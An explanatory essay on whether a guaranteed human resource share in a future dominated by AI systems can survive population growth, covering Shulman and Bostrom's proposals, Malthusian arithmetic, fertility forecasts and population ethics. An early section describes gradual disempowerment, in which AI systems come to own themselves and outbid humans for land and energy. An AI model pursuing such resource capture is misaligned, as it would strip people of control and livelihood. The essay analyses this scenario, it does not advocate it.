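# Whether humanity's resource entitlement covers population growth and reproduction

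## What a guaranteed human share is and why births put it in question

A guaranteed human share is a portion of the world's resources that would belong to humans, by law or treaty, in a future where artificial intelligence (AI) systems own or control most of the rest. Proposals range from a yearly cash income to ownership of distant galaxies. Any such portion can be called the human reserve for short. It may be a stock, such as land or company shares, or a stream, such as a yearly supply of energy.

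A reserve of a given size can support only so many people at a given standard of living, and a population that keeps growing will eventually exceed that number. A share guaranteed to "humanity" is promised to a group whose size depends on how many children its members have, though people who propose such guarantees mostly have those now alive in mind.

### How AI systems could come to hold most resources

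Most people today live on what they or someone in their household earns by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US output at around 60 per cent, a figure that has hardly changed in over a century. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what happens if machines learn to do every economically valuable task better than humans. Wages then shrink as a fraction of all income, and the money goes instead to the owners of the computers, robots and AI models. Few people own much of these. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The paper also allows that AI systems might administer the gains themselves, and in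 its model the people left out fare the same whether a foreign owner or an autonomous AI takes the profits.

All of this could happen without a sudden seizure of power. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, firms that hand decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems outcompete firms that do not, and some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than now, while their part of the economy shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. A human reserve protects against absolute disempowerment but more or less accepts the relative kind.

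The reserve could take several forms. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever humans can), Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main ones by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce the income. A universal basic income pays everyone cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the capital and distributes the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets of their own.

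These schemes respond differently to a birth, although Trammell and Ho do not pursue the point. If each person is guaranteed a set income, the total cost rises with every new recipient (per-capita indexing). If a fund of a given size pays out the same sum however many people claim on it, each birth reduces everyone else's payment (a fixed total). If the state hands out capital only once, a child born later gets only what its parents pass on.

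Births complicate a guaranteed share even if everybody honours it, but it is also uncertain whether anyone would honour it for people whose labour had lost its value. Trammell and Ho take this worry seriously, but they observe that rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute on a large scale. An online essay, *On owning galaxies*, goes further and argues that property rights would not survive superintelligence at all.

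### Shulman and Bostrom's three policies

The best-known version of the bargain comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has, or may have, interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could have very strong claims on resources. They could multiply as fast as someone could build hardware for them, they would probably cost less to keep alive than a human body, and they might think thousands of times faster. Some would be "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom then compare three policies:

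- (A) humans receive all resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries receive all resources;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

They judge these policies from two standpoints. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. Policy B is then best, and C, which withholds one part in ten thousand from the most efficient users, is about 99.99 per cent as good. From an ordinary human standpoint, A is best. They suggest that C may still be more than 90 per cent as desirable, because an economy full of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and a ten-thousandth of it would make humans enormously rich. Someone who does not know which moral theory is right, or which side will end up in power, therefore has reason to give up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C.

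The 99.99 per cent figure is close to plain arithmetic, but the 90 per cent figure is less secure. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic working for Arb Research complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach it, and supposes that they rely on diminishing returns, the idea that more resources hardly help past some high standard of living.

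The claim needs stronger diminishing returns than economists often assume, with a level of wealth beyond which people have nearly everything they could want for themselves. The common assumption is that each tenfold rise in wealth adds the same amount to well-being. Policy C leaves humans with a ten-thousandth of what A gives them, which is four tenfold steps down. If those four steps reduce the value of A by only a tenth, then A must be forty steps above the point at which life is worth nothing to the person living it. Each human would need 10^40 times the resources found at that point.

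Shulman defends roughly that view in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, arguing that a galaxy too remote for anyone to return from is of little use for selfish consumption. A 2026 post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, argues the opposite. Mansions lose their appeal quickly, but resources also buy years of life, and the post argues that the number of years rises almost in proportion to what a person owns. If that is right, a 0.01 per cent share is a far worse deal than it looks.

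Both sides of this dispute reason about resources per person, but Shulman and Bostrom do not say how many people the 0.01 per cent must support. Suppose the economy grows to a million times its present size, so that the human 0.01 per cent is worth a hundred times today's world output. Eight billion people, roughly the present population, would each have a hundred times today's average income. Eighty billion would each have ten times today's average. Eight hundred billion would each have only today's average, and a larger population would be poorer than people are now, even if the digital minds had kept to the agreement throughout.

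Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the comparison and add three possible minimum levels for humanity. The most modest is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The next is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The most ambitious is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10 per cent. The first two are promises to each person, while the third is a promise to a group, and this difference matters if the population grows. At a quadrillionth each, a hundred billion people would be entitled to 0.01 per cent of the resources, but a quadrillion people would be entitled to all of them, leaving nothing for digital minds.

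### Four claims that cannot all hold for ever

Shulman and Bostrom see the danger of unlimited reproduction by digital minds. If every digital mind may draw the same basic income as a human and spend it on making copies, the income per head soon falls below what a human needs to survive. They think society could justifiably restrict the copying. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, and say that societies would probably respond with limits. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue permits on a quota.

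Bostrom and Shulman write that because digital minds can multiply so quickly, a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Humans reproduce much more slowly, but their wording implies that a safety net for humans alone would eventually need such rules too.

The conflict lies between four claims:

1. The human reserve is finite.
2. Every human has a guaranteed claim on it to a decent minimum.
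3. People may have as many children as they wish.
4. On average, they choose enough children to keep the population growing.

Let *R* be what the reserve yields each year, *m* what one person needs each year for the decent minimum, and *N* the number of people alive. The guarantee holds only while *mN* is no greater than *R*, so the reserve can support at most *R*/*m* people. If *N* keeps rising by a steady percentage, however small, it will eventually pass that limit, and the rate determines when. Better technology can delay that date by lowering *m*, though not to zero, since a human body needs food, water and air. New territory can delay it by raising *R*. The guarantee can last only if growth levels off below the limit, which the fourth claim is meant to exclude.

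Each claim is plausible. The first follows from the limits on matter and energy within reach and from the claims others have on them. The second is the purpose of a reserve. The third expresses procreative liberty, the freedom to decide whether, when and how often to have children, which many people count among the most personal freedoms.

The fourth is a forecast, and it may well be false. When mortality is low, a population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each on average. Demographers call this replacement fertility, and many countries are now below it. But Bostrom and Shulman list extreme longevity among the things advanced AI could bring. If old people stop dying, a new generation of the same size adds to the population instead of replacing them.

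Every way to resolve the conflict requires giving up at least part of one of the four claims. Per-capita indexing gives up the first, because the reserve grows with the population. That growth comes at the expense of whoever holds the remaining resources. Since those resources are also finite, indexing raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

If the second claim is dropped, the total stays fixed but the minimum is no longer guaranteed. Later generations then divide the same reserve into smaller shares, or those already included exclude the newcomers, and the loss falls on people who took no part in the agreement.

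The third claim fails if some authority sets a population cap, an enforced upper limit on the number of humans alive at one time. It fails in part under an endowment requirement, like the bond that Shulman and Bostrom mention, where whoever creates a person must first set aside the resources that person will need. Nobody then faces a fixed limit, but the rich may have more children than the poor. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, described the most extreme cap, which would freeze the population at its present number and let each person keep a ten-billionth of the accessible universe. He found this wasteful and preferred some growth, but not so much that every being lives at bare subsistence.

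Giving up the fourth claim is the least demanding option. Perhaps with the help of custom or persuasion, people might choose to have families small enough to keep the population stationary, with births equal to deaths, or to shrink it. Nobody would then lose a right or a payment, but the guarantee would hold only if the forecast of low births proved correct.

### What humanity is owed, how humans divide it, and who may limit births

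Agreeing on the size of the reserve does not settle how it should be divided among people. If humans and digital minds agreed on 0.01 per cent, that would establish what the digital minds owe humanity as a whole, but not whether a family with six children should receive more than a family with one.

How humans divide the reserve among themselves is a separate question, and it affects the incentive to have children. In the interview, Shulman imagines that heat from industry becomes the limit on production on Earth, and that states receive emission quotas in proportion to their human populations, relatively evenly, or according to their past economic contribution. A state gains by growing if quotas follow current population, but if they follow the population on a chosen date, growth doesn't raise its quota and its later citizens each have less.

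Claims on space raise a similar problem. *AI 2040 Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and in its epilogue people receive tradable claims on the resources of space. One reader put each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. If all the claims are handed out at once, a child born the next day depends entirely on its parents. Distributing the resources in rounds, with some held back for a century or a millennium, would leave something for people born later. In the comments on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, one person objected that people would undermine the later rounds by cloning themselves or reproducing very fast. The post's author replied that a person's clones could count as a single claimant and that forcing one's own aims on other offspring would violate their rights, but neither reply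 covers ordinary large families.

A population cap might be prudent without anyone having the right to impose it. It matters whether the limit comes from parents themselves, a human legislature, a treaty with AI systems, or AI systems acting alone. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people could build AI systems to enforce permanent treaties, so a limit that one generation accepts might bind later generations who had no say in it.

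Humans would also find it hard to justify calling every such limit illegitimate. Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions on digital copying by asking whether humans would accept the same rule if they could reproduce as easily as digital minds can. If digital minds must limit their numbers because a shared fund cannot support unlimited claimants, they could ask why humans, who would exhaust it more slowly, should be exempt.

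## How long a fixed share lasts when population grows

How soon humans would exhaust a fixed share depends mainly on how fast their population grows, and little on how large the share is. The usual reasoning about this goes back to *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) by Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist.

### Malthus's model

Malthus contrasted an unchecked population, which grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, with food supply, which grows at best arithmetically, by the same amount in every period. Jones's *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* puts the comparison into formulas. If there is one unit of people and one unit of food at the start, and the population doubles each generation while food rises by one unit, then after *n* generations there are 2^*n* units of people and *n* + 1 units of food. Food per person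 is therefore (*n* + 1)/2^*n*, which is 3/4 after two generations, 1/2 after three, and 9/256, or less than 4 per cent of the starting level, after eight. Eight generations take only two centuries if a population doubles every 25 years, as Jones says it could on the American frontier.

A population cannot keep growing beyond what its food supply can support, so something has to slow the growth. Malthus called anything that raises the death rate, such as famine, disease or war, a positive check, using "positive" to mean active. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, for example through late marriage or abstinence. If preventive checks don't limit growth enough, positive checks will. In these terms, a population cap is a preventive check that an authority enforces.

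Malthus's forecast failed. Food output has risen exponentially since his time, as Jones notes, and has outpaced population. The history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that his conclusion follows inescapably from his premises, but that the premises were wrong. Malthus wrote when death rates in Britain had begun to fall and birth rates had not. That gap produces a burst of rapid growth, but so far each society has gone through it only once. Before industrialization, populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better farming technique usually came before they reached the limit of their food supply.

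Malthus assumed that the food supply rises by a constant amount each generation. A fixed reserve does not rise at all, though productivity growth can make it go further. With a fixed reserve, his conclusion that population outgrows supply depends only on his other premise, that population keeps growing by a steady percentage.

### A ten-thousandth of the Sun

Let *K* be the number of people the reserve can support, *P* the present population and *r* the yearly growth rate. After *t* years there are *P*(1 + *r*)^*t* people. Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives

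*t* = ln(*K*/*P*) / ln(1 + *r*)

If humans received the 0.01 per cent in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, and the resource were the Sun's entire output, which Jones gives as 3.85 × 10^26 watts, their share would be 3.85 × 10^22 watts. Capturing the entire output would take a swarm of collectors around the Sun, as the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960. At 10 kilowatts per person, nearly five times the world average of 2,100 watts that Jones reports, the human share would support about 4 × 10^18 people, some 460 million times the present 8.3 billion. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach that size in about 2,000 years.

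The table applies the same formula to other growth rates and larger shares.

| Yearly growth | 0.01% of the Sun | 0.1% of the Sun | All of the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 years | 22,300 years | 29,200 years |
| 0.5% | 4,000 years | 4,460 years | 5,850 years |
| 1% | 2,010 years | 2,240 years | 2,930 years |
| 2% | 1,010 years | 1,120 years | 1,470 years |

At 1 per cent growth, a share ten times larger lasts only about 230 years longer, because the time it lasts depends on the logarithm of its size. The growth rate matters far more: lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent adds about 220 years, nearly as much as the tenfold share. Negotiating a few more stars for distant descendants would therefore help them little if their population kept growing at 1 per cent.

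Growth could also be much faster than 1 per cent. Tinsley (1980), in *Technical Development and Colonization as Factors in the Long-Term Variation*, assumes eight children per couple and three generations a century, which multiplies a population by 64 every hundred years, or about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the population would be using the whole ten-thousandth of the Sun in roughly 500 years.

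A share of 0.01 per cent would be more than ample if it applied to the Sun's whole output, but too small from the start if it applied only to the sunlight that strikes the Earth. That sunlight amounts to 1.74 × 10^17 watts, and 0.01 per cent of it is close to what humanity already uses. At 10 kilowatts a person, that share would support 1.7 billion people, about a fifth of those now alive.

### Why expansion into space does not help for ever

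Before Jones concluded that settling the galaxy would allow exponential growth to continue, Tinsley had given a reason to doubt it. Settlers spread outwards in a sphere, and the resources within their reach grow with its volume. If the frontier moves at a constant speed *v*, the radius after *t* years is *vt* and the volume is (4/3)π(*vt*)³. The volume increases each year by 4π*v*(*vt*)², and dividing this by the volume gives a proportional growth rate of 3/*t*.

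Faster ships make the sphere larger at every date but do not change its annual growth rate, which is 3 per cent after 100 years, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. Tinsley calculates growth from the radius instead and assumes travel at the speed of light, the fastest that physics permits. The territory then grows by 2 per cent a year when its radius is 150 light-years, and more slowly after that.

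After year 300, a population that grows by 1 per cent a year grows faster than its resources, but it may still have a large surplus to use up before it runs short. Jones's count of 55 stars within 16 light-years allows an estimate of how long that surplus lasts. It rests on four generous assumptions: stars are equally dense everywhere, each is as bright as the Sun, settlers travel at the speed of light, and humans keep 0.01 per cent of every star's output. Even so, the population fills its share after about 4,100 years, when settlers have reached some 900 million stars. That is roughly twice the 2,000 years that one star's share lasts.

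Jones estimates that ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to settle the galaxy. For a share of one ten-thousandth of its 100 billion stars to last until the settlers reached the far side, population growth could average no more than about 0.0045 per cent a year, or one doubling every 15,000 years.

The population could still grow for as long as there were new stars to reach. Adding the same number of people each year would never outpace the expanding sphere of reachable stars, but growth at any constant percentage eventually would.

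### Whether growth will continue

The conclusions so far follow from arithmetic, since a population whose growth rate stays above a fixed positive number will eventually outgrow any fixed reserve. The future growth rate can only be forecast, and most demographers expect it to turn negative within a lifetime.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. In its central projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

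The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier and lower population peak. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026, for the first time in history. They fitted a model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950. The local trend is downward in 219 of them, and none of these trends is levelling off. Most of the recent fall has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling, the groups that used to keep the world average up. They expect the peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), with a population of 9 billion, according to Red Star News's *New Study* (2026).

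They estimate world fertility at about 2.2 children per woman or slightly lower, according to the same news report. This can be below replacement because more girls die before adulthood in poor countries, which raises the worldwide threshold a little above the usual benchmark of 2.1. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives almost the same current figure, 2.24, but projects that the world will drop below 2.1 only around 2050. The two accounts disagree more about the threshold and the speed of the fall than about current fertility.

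Few population projections extend past 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and world population shrinks to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The four scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300, and the highest total is not quite double the present population. If any of the four is right, a reserve with room for twice as many people as today would be enough until 2300, and the ten-thousandth of the Sun would stay almost entirely unused.

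KC's range is so wide because small differences in fertility compound downwards as well as upwards. At 1.5 children per woman, compared with a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population halves roughly every 60 years, and 8.3 billion people would fall to about 290 million after ten generations. In *With a Whimper* (2023), Spears and Geruso stress that fertility rates now normal in much of the world imply a faster and deeper decline than most people realise. A later recovery in fertility would not restore the old numbers. In *Long-term population projections* (2023), Spears, Vyas and colleagues find that the size at which world population settled would depend on when fertility began to climb back towards replacement.

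Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argued in their 2025 book *After the Spike* that a long population decline is likely. They present the evidence more technically in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026), relying on cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. The more familiar period rate is based on one year's births, and it can rise merely because women have the same number of children earlier. Where cohort fertility has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Policies to encourage births can change the annual figures substantially without much affecting how many children women end up having.

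According to Geruso and Spears, childlessness accounts for 38 per cent of the decline in cohort fertility in the rich countries they study. In many populations, even women who have children have too few, on average, to replace the population. A return to growth would therefore require more than persuading childless people to become parents.

All this is strong evidence for the coming decades but much weaker for the 2,000 years (some 70 generations) in the worked example. Geruso and Spears themselves call sustained depopulation "a likely possibility".

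### Selection for large families

The main argument that growth will return is that people who want many children leave more descendants, some of whom share that preference. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued more generally that voluntary restraint eliminates itself. A more recent version of the argument is quantitative.

Collins and Page (2018) draw on studies of twins and families in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. In countries that have moved from high to low birth rates, these studies typically attribute 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size to genes. Before that transition, the figure was close to zero. One likely reason is that contraception and wider choice let inherited differences, such as in how much people want children, affect how many they have.

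Collins and Page then alter the UN's method. The UN assumed that fertility in countries past the transition hovers around a long-run average. They replace this with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *θ* is the average size of the family that a child grows up in, and *h*² is the heritability, which Collins and Page set at 0.3. When families differ in size, *θ* is larger than *f* because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two, but the average child belongs to a family of 2.5. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes *θ* exactly *f* + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, and a country at 1.5 would return to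 2.1 in two generations.

In their simulation, women worldwide average 2.21 children at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption, and the population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. Fertility reaches 2.46 children per woman in Europe and 2.67 in North America. They estimate the chance that world population stabilises this century at below 5 per cent.

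World fertility has fallen faster than this forecast, and is already at about the level that the simulation reached only in 2095–2100. A few years before the forecast, Collins and Oliver Richards had made a bolder prediction, in a working paper quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. Geruso and Spears find no such rebound in cohort fertility. Collins and Page did warn that new ways of life or changes in the environment could delay the increase. A faster cultural decline may also be masking a slow effect of selection, but the equation has no term for that decline. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that the equation implies fertility always rises in countries past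 the transition, whereas it has mostly fallen there for half a century.

Arenberg and colleagues offer a simple model of their own. Women belong to a high-fertility type or a low-fertility type. Each high-type woman has *F* daughters on average, and a fraction *p* of those daughters are high-fertility too. If the daughters of low-type women always stay low-type, the high-fertility group grows only when

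*p* × *F* > 1

If high-type women have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters are also high-type, each woman has an average of 0.96 high-type daughters. The group shrinks even though its members have more than enough children to replace themselves. Arenberg and colleagues also work out a case in which low-type women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters become high-type. The population still declines by a little over 1 per cent a generation, but if retention among high-type women's daughters rises from 80 to 85 per cent, it grows by about 4 per cent a generation. The model shows that inherited fertility does not guarantee growth, but not that decline is likely.

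In the survey data Arenberg and colleagues use, fertility fell from older to younger generations of women in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and fertility fell in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but completed fertility dropped by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019. Both *F* and *p* have therefore been declining.

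*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) reaches the opposite result with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their tradition. In the model, fitted to US and world data and run for ten generations, religious communities with high fertility and high retention gain share until the total population grows again. The dispute is largely about whether such communities can keep both their fertility and their retention high for centuries. A group whose women average five children has about 2.5 daughters per woman, so it needs to retain only a little over two in five of them to avoid shrinking. Few large groups have resisted the general fall in fertility, but under the selection argument a few would be enough to restore population growth.

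One growing community would be enough. If it began with a million people and grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal today's world population in about 900 years and need all of the ten-thousandth of the Sun in about 2,900, even if everyone else died out. Vogl's *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* cites an older description of fertility decline as a race, in which small families must spread by imitation faster than large families spread by descent. Imitation has been faster for a long time. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2026) quotes Geruso and Spears as saying that birth rates have fallen for as long as good records exist. The data can't settle whether this will continue for another 70 generations. A co-author of the Collins and Page paper, replying to a post on Overcoming Bias, accepted that it is a fair question whether fertility will rebound above replacement at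 all.

### What longer lives would do

Both sides of that debate assume lifespans roughly like today's. In a stationary population of *N* people with life expectancy *L*, *N*/*L* people die each year and the same number are born. With 8.3 billion people and a life expectancy of 80, that is about 104 million births a year. If medicine raised life expectancy to 1,000 years and annual births stayed the same, the population would climb for about nine centuries and level off at 104 billion, 12.5 times as many. This one-time increase would use up as much of a reserve as 250 years of 1 per cent growth.

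Even if nobody died, the population would not quickly outgrow its share as long as families stayed small. With births held at 104 million a year, the population would grow by the same number each year and take 37 billion years to fill the ten-thousandth of the Sun. At 1.5 children per couple, it would never fill that share, because each generation would be three quarters the size of the previous one, and all later generations together would add only three times the number of people in the present one.

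Annual births might not stay the same, though. Today's low fertility comes from women who have about three decades in which to bear children and must fit them around education and work. People who stayed young for centuries could space their children much further apart. A couple who had one child a century would have ten in a thousand years, but seldom more than one at home at a time. If every couple did this and deaths were rare, the population would grow by about half a per cent a year, enough to fill the ten-thousandth of the Sun in about 4,000 years.

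## Whether people not yet born have a claim on the share

Population growth threatens a guaranteed share only if people born after the agreement are entitled to part of it. If the share belonged solely to those alive when the agreement was made, no one would owe their descendants anything, however numerous they became.

### Three possible owners

The share could belong to the humans alive at the start, to every human who ever lives, or to humanity as a continuing group. Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that the dead should count as equal beneficiaries, since others can still carry out their wishes. They think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation. If the dead may qualify, it is hard to see why a person must be alive at the start to have a claim.

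Dividing the share only among people alive at the start is the easiest arrangement to administer, because officials count people only once. But a child whose parents had gambled away their portion would have nothing, through no fault of its own.

Equal ownership by every human who ever lives avoids that unfairness, but nobody can work out an equal portion without knowing how many people there will be. If the reserve is a stock that people use up, each portion shrinks as more people are born, even if the population stays constant. Keeping today's population constant would take 104 million births a year, or about 104 billion over the next thousand years. An equal portion would then be less than a thirteenth of what today's 8.3 billion people would each get if they divided the reserve among themselves. A yearly stream avoids this problem because only people alive at the same time compete for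 it.

If humanity owns the share as a group, the share works like a university's endowment. Members benefit from it while they belong and cannot sell the capital. People born later have a claim as members, but their birth does not automatically oblige outsiders to add to the share.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, notes that "humanity" can mean either the humans who now exist or the human species with all its potential genetic descendants. He feels far more loyalty to existing humans. He adds that self-interest gives little reason to side with the descendants, because anyone willing to form a coalition with beings who do not exist yet would do better to choose future AI systems, which will probably be much more powerful. A negotiator who agreed with Barnett might give up room for later population growth in exchange for longer lives for people now alive.

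The distinction is clear on any one day but becomes less clear over time. Loyalty to a fixed list of people excludes a baby born the next morning, which few parents on the list would accept. If newborns join the list, it will eventually include everyone who is ever born, but not those who could have been born and never were.

### A claim to be born and a claim once born

Few people think that a merely possible person has a right to exist. A couple who decide against a third child do not wrong that child, because no such child exists to suffer the loss. But most people think that a child, once born, has a right to food, shelter and a fair start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that future people can have rights of this kind without having a right to exist.

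Some philosophers object that people who do not yet exist cannot have rights. The encyclopedia answers that they will have rights when they exist, and that people alive now can already damage the interests those rights will protect. Someone who buries a bomb with a 150-year timer violates the rights of the people it kills, even though none of them was alive when it was buried.

Whether people not yet born have a claim on the share depends on what a right is. On the will theory, a right-holder must be able to enforce or waive the right, and people in the distant future cannot do either against anyone now alive. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests whether or not the holder can enforce it. The interest theory fits a guarantee of subsistence better, because newborn babies cannot enforce or waive rights either.

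Because the claim arises at birth, parents can increase what others owe. Suppose two communities, each of a million people, share a reserve that yields a decent minimum for four million. One keeps its numbers steady, and the other doubles every generation. After two generations they total five million people, all with the same claim, and an equal division gives each person four fifths of the minimum. The choices of the growing community's members have reduced what the steady community receives, even though nobody had a right to be born into the growing community.

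Promises have a similar structure, since nobody has a right to be given one, but anyone who is given one can insist that it be kept. But a promise normally binds only the person who makes it, while a birth under a universal guarantee binds everyone who shares the reserve. Earlier generations can prepare for these claims by having fewer children or by saving more, which is the subject of John Rawls's principle of just savings. The claims themselves do not determine which they should do.

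### What theories of population imply for human growth

On the total view, creating a happy person improves the world, so growth can be good even if it makes everyone poorer. How much growth depends on how resources turn into well-being. Suppose *N* people equally share a reserve that yields *R* a year. Measure income in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living, and let each person's well-being be the natural logarithm of that income, so that every tenfold rise adds the same amount. Total well-being is then

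*N* × ln(*R*/*N*)

which is greatest when *R*/*N* equals *e*, about 2.7. If 8.3 billion people each had a thousand times the bare income, the total view would favour growth to about 3 trillion, each with 2.7 times the bare income. Each person would have about a seventh as much well-being as before, but with 368 times as many people, the sum would be some 53 times larger.

This resembles, in milder form, what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which holds that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members live very well. Most moral philosophers still find that conclusion unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, although some reply that almost every credible theory leads to a version of it.

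Changing the sum avoids the conclusion but has other implications that are hard to accept. If only average well-being matters, the population of 8.3 billion should not grow at all once growth lowers the average. But on this view it would also be wrong to have a very happy child whenever everyone else is happier still. Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds a set level. With a critical level of 3 in the example, growth should stop when each person has about 55 times the bare income. But these theories lead to what the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding many decent lives below the critical level can be worse than adding a few miserable ones.

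Person-affecting views give no reason to fill the reserve. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson described the idea as favouring "making people happy" but being neutral about "making happy people". If a larger population reduces the shares of people who exist anyway, their loss counts against growth, and the happiness of the newcomers does not offset it. Some philosophers combine the two approaches. Jeff McMahan considers a couple whose third child would be very happy but burden its two siblings. The child's happiness is a reason to have it, the burden on the siblings is a reason not to, and the parents must weigh the two. Nobody has said precisely how much weight each should get, which makes such theories hard to test.

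Shulman and Bostrom reject a strict person-affecting view because it implies there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. That objection does not show that happy lives are worth adding. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that someone can care about the conditions future people live in and still be neutral about how many there are.

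Many people also accept an asymmetry in which there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life, but no reason to create a happy one merely because it would be happy. Applied to the reserve, this view gives no reason for population growth, and none against it until crowding makes new lives not worth living, which is very late to stop. John Stuart Mill set a higher bar. He held that parents should not have a child unless it would have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence".

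Critics find the asymmetry inconsistent because if a child's misery makes the world worse, its happiness ought to make the world better. The philosopher Melinda Roberts answers that the miserable child suffers its loss in a future where it exists, while the happy child who is never born loses well-being only in a future where it does not exist. She holds that the second kind of loss has no moral significance.

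### Why the total view favours digital minds

The total view, which people often use to defend a very large human future, gives no extra weight to being human. If a digital mind gets more well-being than a human from the same resources, using those resources for an additional human results in less total well-being than using them for a digital mind.

Shulman and Bostrom give nine reasons to expect that digital minds would get more from the same resources, including quick copying, fast thinking and low upkeep. To illustrate low upkeep, they suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life.

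Other reasons concern what a mind can feel or want. Natural selection may have made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them by much. Boredom and tolerance also weaken pleasures. An engineer could design a digital mind without these limits. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the engineer could design a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, a desire that is already satisfied. If it consists in goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of them than any human. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a coincidence if minds of exactly human size were the most efficient.

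Some of the nine reasons are weaker than others. The critic from Arb Research notes that fast copying shows that digital minds would be numerous, not that they would use resources efficiently, and that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that these minds would cost little to maintain. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might also get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life if a good life needs variety. But even if digital minds produced only twice as much well-being per unit of energy as humans, the total view would count against spending shared energy on more humans.

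All of this assumes that digital minds have well-being. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, who put the chance that someone will eventually create a computer system with subjective experience at 73 per cent. Their median forecast was that within five years of the first such system, digital minds would together have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. Most doubted that individual minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much in the first decade, and they disagreed about whether digital lives would be good on balance. The sample probably over-represents people who already took the subject seriously.

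In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence by the early 2030s, and billions by 2050. His estimate does not establish whether any of them can feel anything. If they can, their numbers would give them a large claim even without superhuman efficiency.

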